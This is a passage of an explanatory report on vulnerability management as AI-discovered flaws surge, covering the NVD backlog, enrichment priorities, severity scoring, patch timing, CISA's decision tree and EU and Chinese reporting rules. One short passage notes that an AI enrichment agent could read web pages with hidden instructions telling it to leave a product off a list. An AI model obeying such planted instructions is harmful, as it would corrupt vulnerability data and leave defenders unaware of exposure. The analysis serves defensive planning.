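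NIST did not set a new date. In March 2025, it said submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and its old processing rates were no longer enough, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it* (2025). In April, it deferred further work on records from before 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* (2025). For at least the next few months, two important figures on the database's public dashboard were wrong, so outsiders could not easily tell how long the queue was.

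### The backlog in 2025

NIST's queue grew in 2025 even though its analysts worked much faster. In the announcement of its new policy, NIST (2026) said they had enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year.

| 2025 | Records |
|---|---|
| Arrived | 48,171 |
| Enriched | Nearly 42,000 |
| Added to the backlog | About 6,200 |
| Backlog at the end of the year | Over 27,000 |
| Implied backlog at the start | About 21,000 |

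The arrival count is the one Infosecurity Magazine used, which is slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The implied starting backlog fits the 19,860 records waiting in mid-November 2024, so the figures are roughly consistent despite coming from different sources.

In Faghani's queue model, an average of about 4,000 records arrived each month and analysts processed about 3,500. If analysts had processed 5,000 every month, they would have handled the year's arrivals and cut the backlog by nearly 12,000. Better management could therefore have solved the problem at 2025's volume. In November 2026, however, 17,223 records arrived, more than three times what the analysts could process in their best month.

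NIST reports that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. The catalogue gained about 18,300 records in 2020, so NIST probably means that submissions reached 263% of the 2020 level, an increase of 163%. Either way, submissions grew far faster than funding for analysts.

### Enriching only priority records

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of records. The first covers flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. NIST aims to enrich these records within one business day of CISA listing the flaw. The other two groups cover flaws in software that the US federal government uses and in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it. This includes software that runs with special privileges, controls access to data or has direct access to a network. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich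 only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems and identity management systems among the examples.

The NVD still lists all other records, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026. Programs that fetch the data automatically still receive the older label, "Deferred", according to NIST's (2022) list of status labels, which it updated in April.

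The relabelling made the official queue much shorter without enriching any records. jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) found that category changes and days without dashboard updates made it impractical to trace where the old records had gone. Without a product list in the record, the hospital's scanner misses the viewer whether the record is labelled "awaiting analysis" or "not scheduled".

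In the example, the browser clearly qualifies as critical software. The image library may not, since it has no special privileges of its own, but it would qualify if the government uses it. To establish that, an analyst would have to know that federal computers run products containing the library, and the obvious place to check would be a complete product list.

Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record. This helps people who already know that a flaw matters to them, such as a vendor whose customers are asking about it. It does little for the hospital's staff, who would have to find the record without the scanner's help before they could ask.

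NIST says it has always put known exploited flaws first. The inspector general examined 226 such flaws from February 2024 to December 2025 and found that analysts had not enriched 34% of them within one weekday. NIST had no deadline for these flaws at the time, so its one-day target is an improvement if the analysts meet it.

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) covers the 13,441 records published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST had left 5,099 (38%) unscheduled and analysed 6,759. At most 8,342 had priority, so up to 1,583 priority records were still waiting. Bos published the study for a company that sells replacement data and so has a reason to stress the gaps. However, the count contradicts the impression of Booth's talk given on jericho.blog, that NIST would leave most records unenriched.

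The analysts processed about 3,400 records a month in that period, slightly fewer than in 2025. If 62% of records also had priority in November, about 10,700 priority records arrived that month, twice the most the analysts had ever processed in a month. The priority share may have fallen as AI tools moved on to obscure projects, but it would have to fall to 29% to keep priority records within 5,000 a month.

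### Data from the people who publish the record

The CNAs that publish CVE records can supply much of the data themselves. The inspector general found that by August 2025, nearly 80% of organisations in the CVE Program included severity scores with their submissions. These scores may also reflect private information, whereas NIST's analysts can use only public information.

CNAs also have to name the affected product and versions. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), a machine-written briefing, reports that the NVD was to start including these details on 17 June 2026, and that this would change about 95% of existing records. A scanner can then match at least some products that no NIST analyst has looked at.

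The quality of this data varies, however. One CNA may enter "ImageLib" and another "image-lib for Linux". At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in shared code to the products that include it. Customers then get false alarms that someone has to resolve by hand.

### CISA's parallel programme

CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, while NIST's was barely running. CISA's analysts add weakness types, links and missing severity scores. They also record information for a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to act. At first they added product lists too, but stopped in December 2024, partly because the lists took so long. Since then, NIST has been the only federal source of product lists.

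CISA invited NIST to announce the programme jointly, but NIST did not take part. Both agencies used the same contractor, and the inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases by the end of 2025 in which both had done the same task for the same flaw. NIST's lawyers replied that CISA had started a programme that duplicated work the law assigns to NIST.

NIST's software made the overlap worse. From July 2024, the NVD displayed CISA's scores and weakness types beside its own. But NIST's internal system required an analyst to fill in every field before publishing a record, and it could not attribute a field to CISA. NIST did not want to present CISA's work as its own, so until March 2025 its analysts repeated work already visible on the same website.

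The duplication cost NIST about $200,000 in roughly 20 months, or less than $10 for each repeated task. Ending it makes sense, but the savings would fall far short of paying for the missing capacity.

### Commercial and open databases

Security companies sell enriched data, and some open projects provide similar data for free. OpenCVE, an open-source service, uses AI with manual curation to add vendor and product names, and planned to add standard product names later.

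The inspector general surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter about the NVD. Of those who replied, 75% said they had relied less on the database since the backlog began, but 80% agreed that it still provides data they cannot get elsewhere. Because the signatories had already complained about the database, the first figure probably overstates how many users rely on it less, and the second is more persuasive.

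| Source | Severity score | Product list | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | If missing or clearly unsupported | Yes, with standard names | Priority records only |
| CNAs | Nearly 80% of them supply one | Names and versions | Inconsistent naming |
| Vulnrichment | If missing | From May to December 2024 only | No current product lists |
| OpenCVE | Not its first focus | Vendor and product names | Standard names still planned |

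If NIST stopped scoring, most users would still find a score somewhere, but they would have much more trouble replacing the product lists. A large bank can buy a commercial feed, and its staff can compare sources when the data conflicts. The hospital may be able to afford only the free data, which many cheap or open-source scanners also use.

### Scorers who rarely agree

NIST used to calculate its own severity score for every record, even when the CNA had supplied one. It argued that vendors might score their own flaws too low, and that one trained team could compare flaws in different vendors' products on the same basis.

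The inspector general tested how consistent such scoring is. Three of the office's specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw. Of the 69 flaws with usable results, the two scorers made the same set of choices for eight, or 12%.

This overstates the disagreement, because two people counted as disagreeing if they differed on even one of the eight choices. If two people agree on each choice about 76% of the time, and the choices are independent, they agree on all eight about 12% of the time. Many mismatched pairs may also have produced similar scores, although one different choice can change a score considerably, as with the image library's two scores. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and have their scores checked, so they may well agree more often than the specialists did, but it gave no agreement rate.

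The test supports using the CNA's score more than calculating a second one. If even experts often differ, a second score may mostly give users two numbers to reconcile. NIST did not give the inspector general evidence that vendors' scores were biased, though they may still be. A good compromise would be for NIST to rescore a random sample of each CNA's records every year and publish the average difference. Users would then know which vendors tend to score their flaws low, and NIST would need to score only a few records.

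NIST stopped duplicate scoring in April 2026, except when a score clearly conflicts with the rules or the public evidence, or when a user asks for a review. The inspector general estimated that scoring less would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST and the inspector general also disagreed about the law, which requires NIST to "assign severity metrics" to flaws in open-source software. NIST's lawyers read this as a duty to score, while the inspector general pointed out that the law does not require NIST to use CVSS or calculate every score itself.

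### NIST asks how to use AI

On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information on modernising the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with 30 questions and responses due by 13 October. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that NIST wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system and considers periodic scanning and manual repair increasingly inadequate.

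NIST asked which tasks AI can take over and which people should still review, according to TechInformed. It also asked how others could audit the results. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores will be good enough. This is worth settling first, because an AI system that fills in a poor format faster will still give scanners poor data.

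NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes work already under way on V-etalon, an AI tool for enrichment that the agency planned to release on GitHub, and on a new version of the product-naming scheme. NIST also planned to discuss how an AI agent could enrich records, including early results from the NVD, at its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) on 17 September. The webinar announcement included no accuracy figures.

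The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, answered the request together with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and they propose structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. Looking beyond the database is sensible, because much of an NVD analyst's work is correcting or completing what a record's publisher put in it.

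### How well AI could do the work

The volume of records alone makes a strong case for AI enrichment. If an analyst could check an AI-drafted entry in ten minutes, about 18 full-time analysts could handle November's records, instead of the 108 needed if each record takes an hour. Some participants in the CVE Program forum said AI already helps them enrich records at scale, but they gave no error rates.

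The evidence on how well AI identifies weakness types is mixed. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at naming the exact weakness. A model may detect the memory error in the image library but call it an out-of-bounds read when it is an out-of-bounds write. Okeke concluded that models can narrow the options but should not make the final choice. He checked the models' answers against NVD data, which may contain mistakes, so some of the models' apparent errors could be mistakes in the database. If AI starts filling in those labels, later tests that use them will partly compare one model with another.

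A mistaken weakness type does limited harm because the hospital still needs the same update, but a mistaken severity score matters more. When the inspector general repeated the scoring test with an AI model, the results were about as inconsistent as the specialists'. However, consistency doesn't show whether scores are too high, as Claude's often were in Anthropic's programme. Erick Galinkin suggests having the model judge each element of a score separately. This should help because the formula can then do the arithmetic, but the model could still exaggerate every element.

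Product lists are the best place to start using models, because these lists take the most time and a program can confirm that each listed product and version exists. It can't as easily confirm that the list is complete. If a model adds the wrong product, somebody will probably notice the false alarm and report it, but leaving out an affected product causes no alarm. Reviewers should therefore spend their time looking for missing products, especially for flaws that attackers are using.

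An AI agent would also read web pages written by strangers, who could hide instructions in them to leave a product off the list. The agent could also enrich false records, like those about SQLite, within minutes unless it first checked them against the real code.

### Rebuilding the centre or moving the work

NIST could try to enrich every record again, though the cost can be estimated only very roughly. Judging from CISA's share, the database had about $7.6 million in 2023. Analysts enriched at most about 29,000 records that year, so the cost was at least $260 a record. At that rate, enriching a year of records at November's pace would cost more than $50 million. The true figure would be lower because some of the 2023 budget paid for servers and other fixed costs, but even half of $50 million is more than three times that budget.

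The alternative is to require each CNA to supply complete data. The capacity to do this work would then grow with the number of CNAs, and the people doing it would know the software. The company that makes the browser can list its affected versions in minutes, while an outside analyst has to search for them. But some CNAs will do the job badly, and those that cover other people's code often lack the details. The two volunteers would also have to learn a naming scheme that large companies have failed to master.

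Moving only the product data would avoid most of these problems. The CVE Program could refuse to publish a record until an automated check confirmed that it named a real product and a possible range of versions. CNAs covering abandoned software could ask for an exception. NIST would run the dictionary, and its analysts would handle the exceptions and the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NIST is already developing a console that lets vendors add dictionary entries instead of sending them by email. It should finish the console before the product data becomes compulsory, or analysts will have to type in the new entries by hand.

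Neither NIST nor the image library's volunteers can list every product that includes the library, because many are closed source. Only the viewer's vendor knows what is in the viewer. Olandt recommended that vendors publish a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and include a package URL for each component, a standard identifier showing where the code came from. The hospital's scanner could then find the library in the viewer's list and match it to the CVE record without waiting for an analyst to connect the two.

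## Getting fixes installed before attackers use the flaw

Once the scanner has found the flaw in the viewer, the hospital's staff can install the vendor's update. Attackers can study the same update, so the hospital is at greatest risk during the patch gap, when the fix is public but not yet installed on its machines.

### What a fix gives away

A security fix usually changes the code close to the flaw. The image library's new version adds a length check, and anyone who compares it with the old version can see which length the old code failed to check. People can also compare versions of a closed-source product, though it takes more skill. Comparing versions used to be slow specialist work, but a language model can now do much of it. Greig reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches, and that the researchers think some attackers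 may now find this easier than looking for zero-days.

When software is open source, attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix before the fix is released. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a Chrome fix becomes visible once it is in the public code, but normally takes weeks to reach most users. Chrome's developers therefore copy fixes, depending on their severity, directly into the version people are already running.

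Faghani has a formula for how long users are exposed. If both times are counted from the day the fix comes out, it is

exposure = max(0, T − δ/m)

where T is the time users take to install the fix, δ is the time attackers would need to build a reliable exploit without AI, and m is how much AI speeds them up. Suppose the hospital takes 43 days and attackers working by hand need 30. The hospital is then exposed for 13 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times as fast, their exploit is ready on day 3 and the exposure grows to 40 days. Any further speed-up can add at most three more days, whereas each day the hospital saves on installation removes a full day of exposure. A hospital that installed every fix within 30 days used to be safe in this example, and is now exposed for 27 days.

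### Three days or 242 days

Published figures for how quickly attacks follow disclosure differ widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites an average of three days from the security company Rapid7. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives the share of exploited flaws that attackers tried within a day, a week and a month, based on reports from servers running the company's software. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a median of 242 days using CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

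| Source | Flaws covered | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 43 high- and critical-severity flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation | Average 3 days; 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Publication to first attack seen | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| Heaton | 1,732 flaws in the KEV catalogue | Publication to KEV listing | Median 242 days; 25% within a week |

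Heaton's figure overstates how long attacks take to begin. CISA only started the catalogue in 2021, so a flaw published and attacked in 2017 appears to have gone unattacked for four years. CISA may also list a flaw well after the first attack. Rapid7's figure is too short if it covers mainly recent flaws, because it can't yet include those that attackers first use next year. Its "average" is also probably a median. If 29% of the flaws took more than a week to be attacked, the others would need to average about a day for the mean to be as low as three days. CrowdSec counts only the attacks its rules detect, and it counts attempts, many of which may fail.

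All three sets of figures leave out flaws that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority. Suppose vendors disclose 1,000 flaws in one month. Attackers use ten of them after an average of three days, and another ten after an average of 400 days. A report written at the end of the first month gives an average of three days, and one written two years later gives about 200, although attackers' behavior did not change. Attackers use only 1% of the flaws in the first month.

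The deadline of about three days therefore applies only to the few flaws that attackers choose first, and the hospital's staff don't know in advance which those will be.

### How long installation takes

The best-known installation figures come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws, but its data covers incidents up to October 2025, before most of the AI-driven increase.

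*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports slower patching. Moody's, the credit rating company, used February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years and found a median time to patch of 87 days for KEV flaws and 107 days for the rest.

The two medians for KEV flaws probably differ because Verizon and Moody's measure different things. Verizon counts from when somebody detects the flaw on a machine. Most of its flaws had no complete fix, so its 43-day median can only describe those that did. Moody's counts from disclosure, and half of its flaws were still unfixed at its median of 87 days. The Moody's figure is more useful for judging how many machines are open to attack, though it covers a different group of organisations.

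Moody's figures also suggest that a KEV listing does surprisingly little to speed up fixes. Organisations fixed listed flaws, which attackers were known to use, only about 20 days sooner than other flaws.

### Which update to install first

A hospital with hundreds of pending updates has to decide which to install first. Ranking them by CVSS severity score still leaves a very long list of urgent work, because about half of 2026's CVE records are rated high or critical.

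The KEV catalogue narrows this list to flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, and if there is reliable evidence of attacks. A listing is strong evidence of danger, but it comes too late for the first victims, and a flaw missing from the catalogue isn't necessarily safe.

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to identify dangerous flaws earlier. Each day it estimates the probability that somebody will record an attempt to use a given flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a model trained on past attacks, with inputs such as the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public. The estimate covers the whole world, so it can't account for whether the hospital keeps the vulnerable machine behind a firewall.

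CISA's Vulnrichment programme records data for SSVC, a method that uses a decision tree instead of a single score. The version in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* has four questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can strangers reach the machine over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Does the attack give them partial or total control? The 16 possible sets of answers lead to deadlines ranging from three days to the machine's next scheduled upgrade.

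In this invented example, the hospital has four flaws to fix.

| Flawed system | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Public | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records database | 9.8 | 1% | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Appointment website | 8.8 | 5% | No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| Scan viewer | 7.8 | 0.5% | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |

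If the hospital's staff ranked the flaws by severity, they would fix the database first and the gateway last. Any of the exploitation data would put the gateway first, because attackers are already using its flaw and can reach it from anywhere. An attacker would have to get inside the hospital's network to use the database's flaw.

The deadlines change when a system's exposure or the attacks on it change. If the staff take the appointment website off the public internet, its deadline moves from 14 days to the next upgrade. If attackers start sending harmful images and CISA adds the viewer's flaw to the catalogue, the viewer gets a 14-day deadline.

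The viewer also shows that the tree can give a flaw too low a priority. Strangers can't connect to the hospital's workstations, so the answer to the second question is no. But staff open scans from other clinics every day, and a harmful image could easily arrive that way. Someone who knows how the hospital works should move the viewer up the list.

Another weakness is that the tree considers each flaw separately. Securin, a security company, describes an internet-facing server with one flaw and an internal Windows system with another. The tree defers both, but an attacker could use the first to get in and the second to take over the network. The records database would be a natural next target for someone who broke in through the gateway.

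### Three days for US agencies

In June, CISA (2026) made this decision tree binding on US federal civilian agencies through directive BOD 26-04. The agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026. An earlier directive set deadlines for KEV flaws and required agencies to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the earlier directive had no penalty for missing the deadlines.

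For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already broken in, because installing a fix doesn't remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that staff decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether they need to investigate. Within a day, they should save evidence that a restart would erase, and then install the fix. They should finish a report on what happened within three days.

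The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The medians of 43 and 87 days support this, although they cover many kinds of organisations, and a federal agency under orders may do better. The security company runZero counted only 31 KEV entries with a three-day deadline when the directive came out, but expected many more.

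Agencies may not have the information they need to apply the tree. Garrity calculated in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published SSVC data for only 45.8% of CVE records. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing data, but the gap is real, and agencies have to assess the other flaws themselves.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. This is safer but creates more urgent work. If a flaw gives attackers total control of a public system, the assumption shortens the deadline from 14 days to three, even if nobody has attacked the system. FedRAMP also lets companies block an attack temporarily instead of repairing the flaw at once, which makes short deadlines much easier to meet. Companies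 that aren't ready in December can keep their approval under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027.

### Releasing fixes more often

Microsoft releases most of its fixes in a monthly bundle. Poireault reports that three consecutive bundles each set a company record for the number of fixes, and by October Infosecurity Magazine counted more than 1,400 flaws in a single bundle. The hospital can test and install many of these fixes together, so a large bundle takes less work than the number of fixes suggests.

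Scheduled releases delay fixes. A fix that is ready at a random point in the month waits about 15 days on average for the next monthly release, compared with 3.5 days for a weekly release and less than two for a twice-weekly one. Waiting is fairly safe for closed software as long as nobody else finds the flaw, but with open-source software, attackers may be able to read the change while users wait for the release.

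Chrome's developers are therefore shortening the wait. In July 2026 they were moving to a new major version every two weeks and security updates every week. They were also trying out two security updates a week. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release now take one to two days.

After that, the main delay is often that people put off restarting Chrome, which downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Companies can already force a restart after a set time, which would be a sensible setting for the hospital's office computers.

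Google has also begun moving all of Chrome's outside components to automatic updates that follow the latest upstream versions. Chrome and its related projects depend on more than 2,300 such components. If the browser in the running example did this, it would pick up the image library's fix even if nobody labelled it as a security fix, which would avoid the problem distributors had with Copy Fail. Google adds automated safety checks because automatic updates can also bring in new bugs, or a malicious change if someone takes over a project.

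### Letting AI write the fix

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. AI now drafts fixes for most of the browser's vulnerabilities. One AI agent proposes several fixes, and another criticises them and picks the best. Other agents write tests that run on the systems Chrome supports. A human developer then reviews the result.

The numbers show that this process can produce fixes faster than was possible before. The quality of the fixes can't be judged from these numbers, because Google doesn't report how many drafts its developers reject or how many released fixes later fail. Chrome also has a large paid team and extensive automated testing. The image library's volunteers could get a draft from a similar model, but they would have to review it themselves, possibly with far fewer tests to catch a mistake.

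Writing the fix faster also doesn't help much in an emergency. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, development, testing, review by partners such as mobile networks, delivery and activation. Vendors can usually speed up triage and development once they know a flaw is urgent, and partners often make exceptions. Testing and delivery take most of the remaining time, so AI agents that write tests probably save more time in an emergency than agents that write fixes.

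Updates are delivered slowly partly by design. Many devices check for them only at set intervals, and vendors often send an update to a few users first so they can stop the rollout if it causes problems. A vendor could send it to everyone at once, but then a serious mistake would also reach everyone.

### Turning off the flawed part

A vendor can sometimes protect users before it has a fix. Silvanovich describes feature flags, switches in a program that the vendor can change remotely. In 2019, Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could listen in before the other person answered. Some vendors can also switch off individual media formats this way.

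A flag can reach users quickly because it is tiny. It is also safer than a rushed patch because the vendor can test the program with the flag on and off long before an emergency.

Losing a feature may seriously inconvenience users, so some vendors prepare a replacement. Meta built two versions of a video-calling library into the same program, with a flag to choose between them. If the new version causes trouble, Meta can move users back to the old one. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could instead include two different libraries that do the same job and switch if one has a flaw. The viewer's vendor could do this with image libraries, but it would have to test, maintain and fix both.

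Until the update arrives, the hospital's staff could block images from outside or open them only on a computer that has no access to patient records. Firewall rules gave some websites similar temporary protection against PHP2Shell. These measures can fail if an attacker finds another route to the flaw, so the hospital still needs the update.

### When speed does harm

A bad update can do more damage than the flaw it fixes. Silvanovich's worst case is an update that "bricks" a device, leaving it unable to work or to receive a corrected update. Users can replace a broken phone app with the next version from an app store, but they have to send a bricked phone back for repair. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Although that update wasn't a security fix, a rushed fix sent to the same machines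 could fail in the same way. Users who have lost work to a bad update are less likely to install the next one.

A hurried fix may also leave part of the flaw in place. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* gives the example of Grafana, a program for displaying data. Its developers released a fix in May 2025, a researcher found a way around it on 11 June, and the second fix came out on 17 July. Attackers could learn from the first fix where to look, and the flaw was still exploitable. Incomplete fixes are an old problem. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public, and that more thorough fixes might have prevented them.

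Medical and industrial equipment often can't be updated within days. The maker of a hospital scanner has to check that new software doesn't affect the scanner's readings or safety, and the hospital usually can't change the software without the maker's approval. A factory may be able to restart a machine's controller only during a planned shutdown. CISA's directive makes some allowance for such cases. Machines that aren't publicly accessible get longer deadlines, and agencies can ask CISA for help when a patch is especially hard to install.

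Products that their makers no longer support are even harder to protect, because they may never get a fix. Wiley Rein points out that the directive doesn't address flaws without a patch. The hospital can replace the product, disconnect it, or separate it from the rest of the network so that a break-in can't spread.

The simulation that Faghani used to compare backlogs also produced risk scores: 0.657 with repair capacity doubled, 0.828 with the connections between machines weakened by 60%, and 0.623 with both. Faghani claims in the abstract that such separation can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair in networks built around a few highly connected machines. The simulated network was of this kind, but faster repair gave the lower risk score. Separation is still the best option for a machine that nobody can repair.

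### Fixing everything or only what attackers use

Some people argue that organisations should install every fix quickly. Silvanovich assumes in Project Zero's new policy that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch is out. If so, an organisation that waits for a KEV listing is relying on somebody else to be attacked first. That is unwise for machines on the public internet, given CrowdSec's finding that 36% of exploited flaws came under attack within a day.

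The other view is that most of this effort is wasted. Rapid7 found 43 newly exploited serious flaws in a quarter when the CVE catalogue gained more than 30,000 records, or about one for every 700 records. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek told Pogorelec that company boards mistake the surge in discovered flaws for a surge in attacks, which "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned attackers using AI.

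Suppose the hospital has 1,000 unfixed flaws, and attackers will use ten of them this month. If a good ranking puts eight of those ten among the first 50, the staff can prevent 80% of the danger with 5% of the work. To be sure of fixing the other two, they would have to fix all of the remaining 950, so with limited staff, following the ranking is a better plan than trying to fix everything.

But this depends on attackers continuing to choose flaws in predictable ways. EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of which date from a time when building an exploit took skill and attackers concentrated on popular products. If AI makes it easy to attack obscure software too, the ranking will miss more of the flaws that matter. A flaw that is safe to leave unpatched now may also become dangerous later. Of the flaws in Heaton's count, 45% entered the KEV catalogue more than a year after publication, although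 the catalogue's late start exaggerates this figure.

The example also assumes that every fix takes the same amount of work to install. One Chrome restart can install hundreds of fixes, so ranking them would take longer than installing them all. The hospital should let its browsers update themselves and rank fixes only for systems where staff must test them before installing, such as the viewer and the gateway. Each product that can safely update itself leaves staff more time for the rest.

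## Reporting to governments

The vendor of the hospital's viewer may have to tell a government about the flaw before a fix exists. EU law requires this once attackers are using the flaw, and Chinese law requires it for any flaw a vendor learns of. The United States invites reports through a new clearing house but doesn't compel them. Some agencies that might read a report help repair flaws, and others use flaws to spy.

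### The EU's 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a flaw is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Failed probes like those that decoy servers recorded before the PHP fix would probably not count. Manufacturers also don't have to report the thousands of AI-found flaws that nobody has attacked.

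The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack, and a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available or, for a severe incident, a month after the notification. A vendor that knew of an attack before 11 September doesn't have to report it, but must report any later attack it learns of, even if the flaw is old.

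Vendors file through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national response team of one country, normally the one where the vendor makes most of its decisions about product security. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the vendor sells the product.

The image library's two volunteers have no such duty, because they sell nothing. Open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support a project's development, must report from 11 December 2027, to the extent that they are involved in developing the products.

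A report may describe a flaw that has no fix, so the law allows the national team to delay sharing it. A vendor can also claim "particularly exceptional circumstances" in its 72-hour notification, and ENISA then receives only part of the report until the national team releases the rest. Article 16(2) of the Act gives three grounds for this:

- Attackers are known to have used the flaw only in that team's country.
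- Sharing the report would go against that country's essential interests.
- Sharing it would itself create an imminent high risk.

The delay could matter a lot. If the vendor sells in all 27 EU countries, 27 teams and ENISA may hold the report. At the invented leak rate from the PHP example, 0.1% per organisation per day, the chance of a leak within 30 days is 57%, compared with 3% if only one team has the full report. Vendors give the general nature of the exploit on the forms, so a leak might reveal only roughly where the flaw is, but Chainguard found the PHP flaw from less information than that.

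A government could misuse the essential interests ground to keep a flaw from its neighbours while its own spies use it. The vendor has to claim the ground itself, which offers some protection, but a government could pressure the vendor to do so.

### A launch with manual forms

The platform opened on time, but ENISA published the list of national teams only a week before the launch and the web address only one day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Vendors therefore had no chance to rehearse on the live system. Their software also can't submit reports automatically, so, as ComplexDiscovery noted, a person has to fill in a form for every report under a deadline.

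In mid-October the platform was still available only in English, and its 72-hour counter was wrong. The counter showed the notification as due 48 hours after the vendor submitted the early warning, so a vendor that sent its warning quickly could appear late when it wasn't. If the platform is down, vendors have to file when it returns, though they can contact their national team directly in the meantime.

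Manual forms are tolerable because few flaws must be reported. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in a quarter. If each affected ten vendors in the EU and each vendor filed three forms for each flaw, the whole EU would file about 1,300 forms a quarter. Requiring vendors to report every flaw would be unworkable on this platform.

ComplexDiscovery also points out that the Act's article on penalties doesn't take effect early, so fines seem to apply only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a vendor that doesn't report risks little. Outsiders may not learn how many vendors comply until September 2028, when ENISA's first report on trends is due.

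### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, even if no one has exploited them. The report must cover the product and versions affected, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. The same rules restrict publication before a fix is available and bar finders from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore report a flaw to the product's vendor but not to CERT/CC, which is based in the United States.

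The ministry shares the reports it receives with the police ministry and with China's national response team. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the response team passes reports to partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's hacking abroad.

This is good evidence that spies can get the reports, but it doesn't show that they have attacked anyone with a flaw a vendor reported. Microsoft said in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but the groups may also have become better at finding flaws themselves. Proving the link would require matching a report to a later attack, and outsiders can't see the reports.

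Vendors have reason to take the rule seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library, to the library's maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

### What the viewer's vendor must file

Suppose the viewer's vendor is based in the Netherlands and sells in the EU and China. On Monday 1 March 2027, a researcher tells the vendor about the flaw in the image library. A week later, a customer sends evidence that an attacker has used a harmful image to take over a workstation.

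| Date and time | What happens | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
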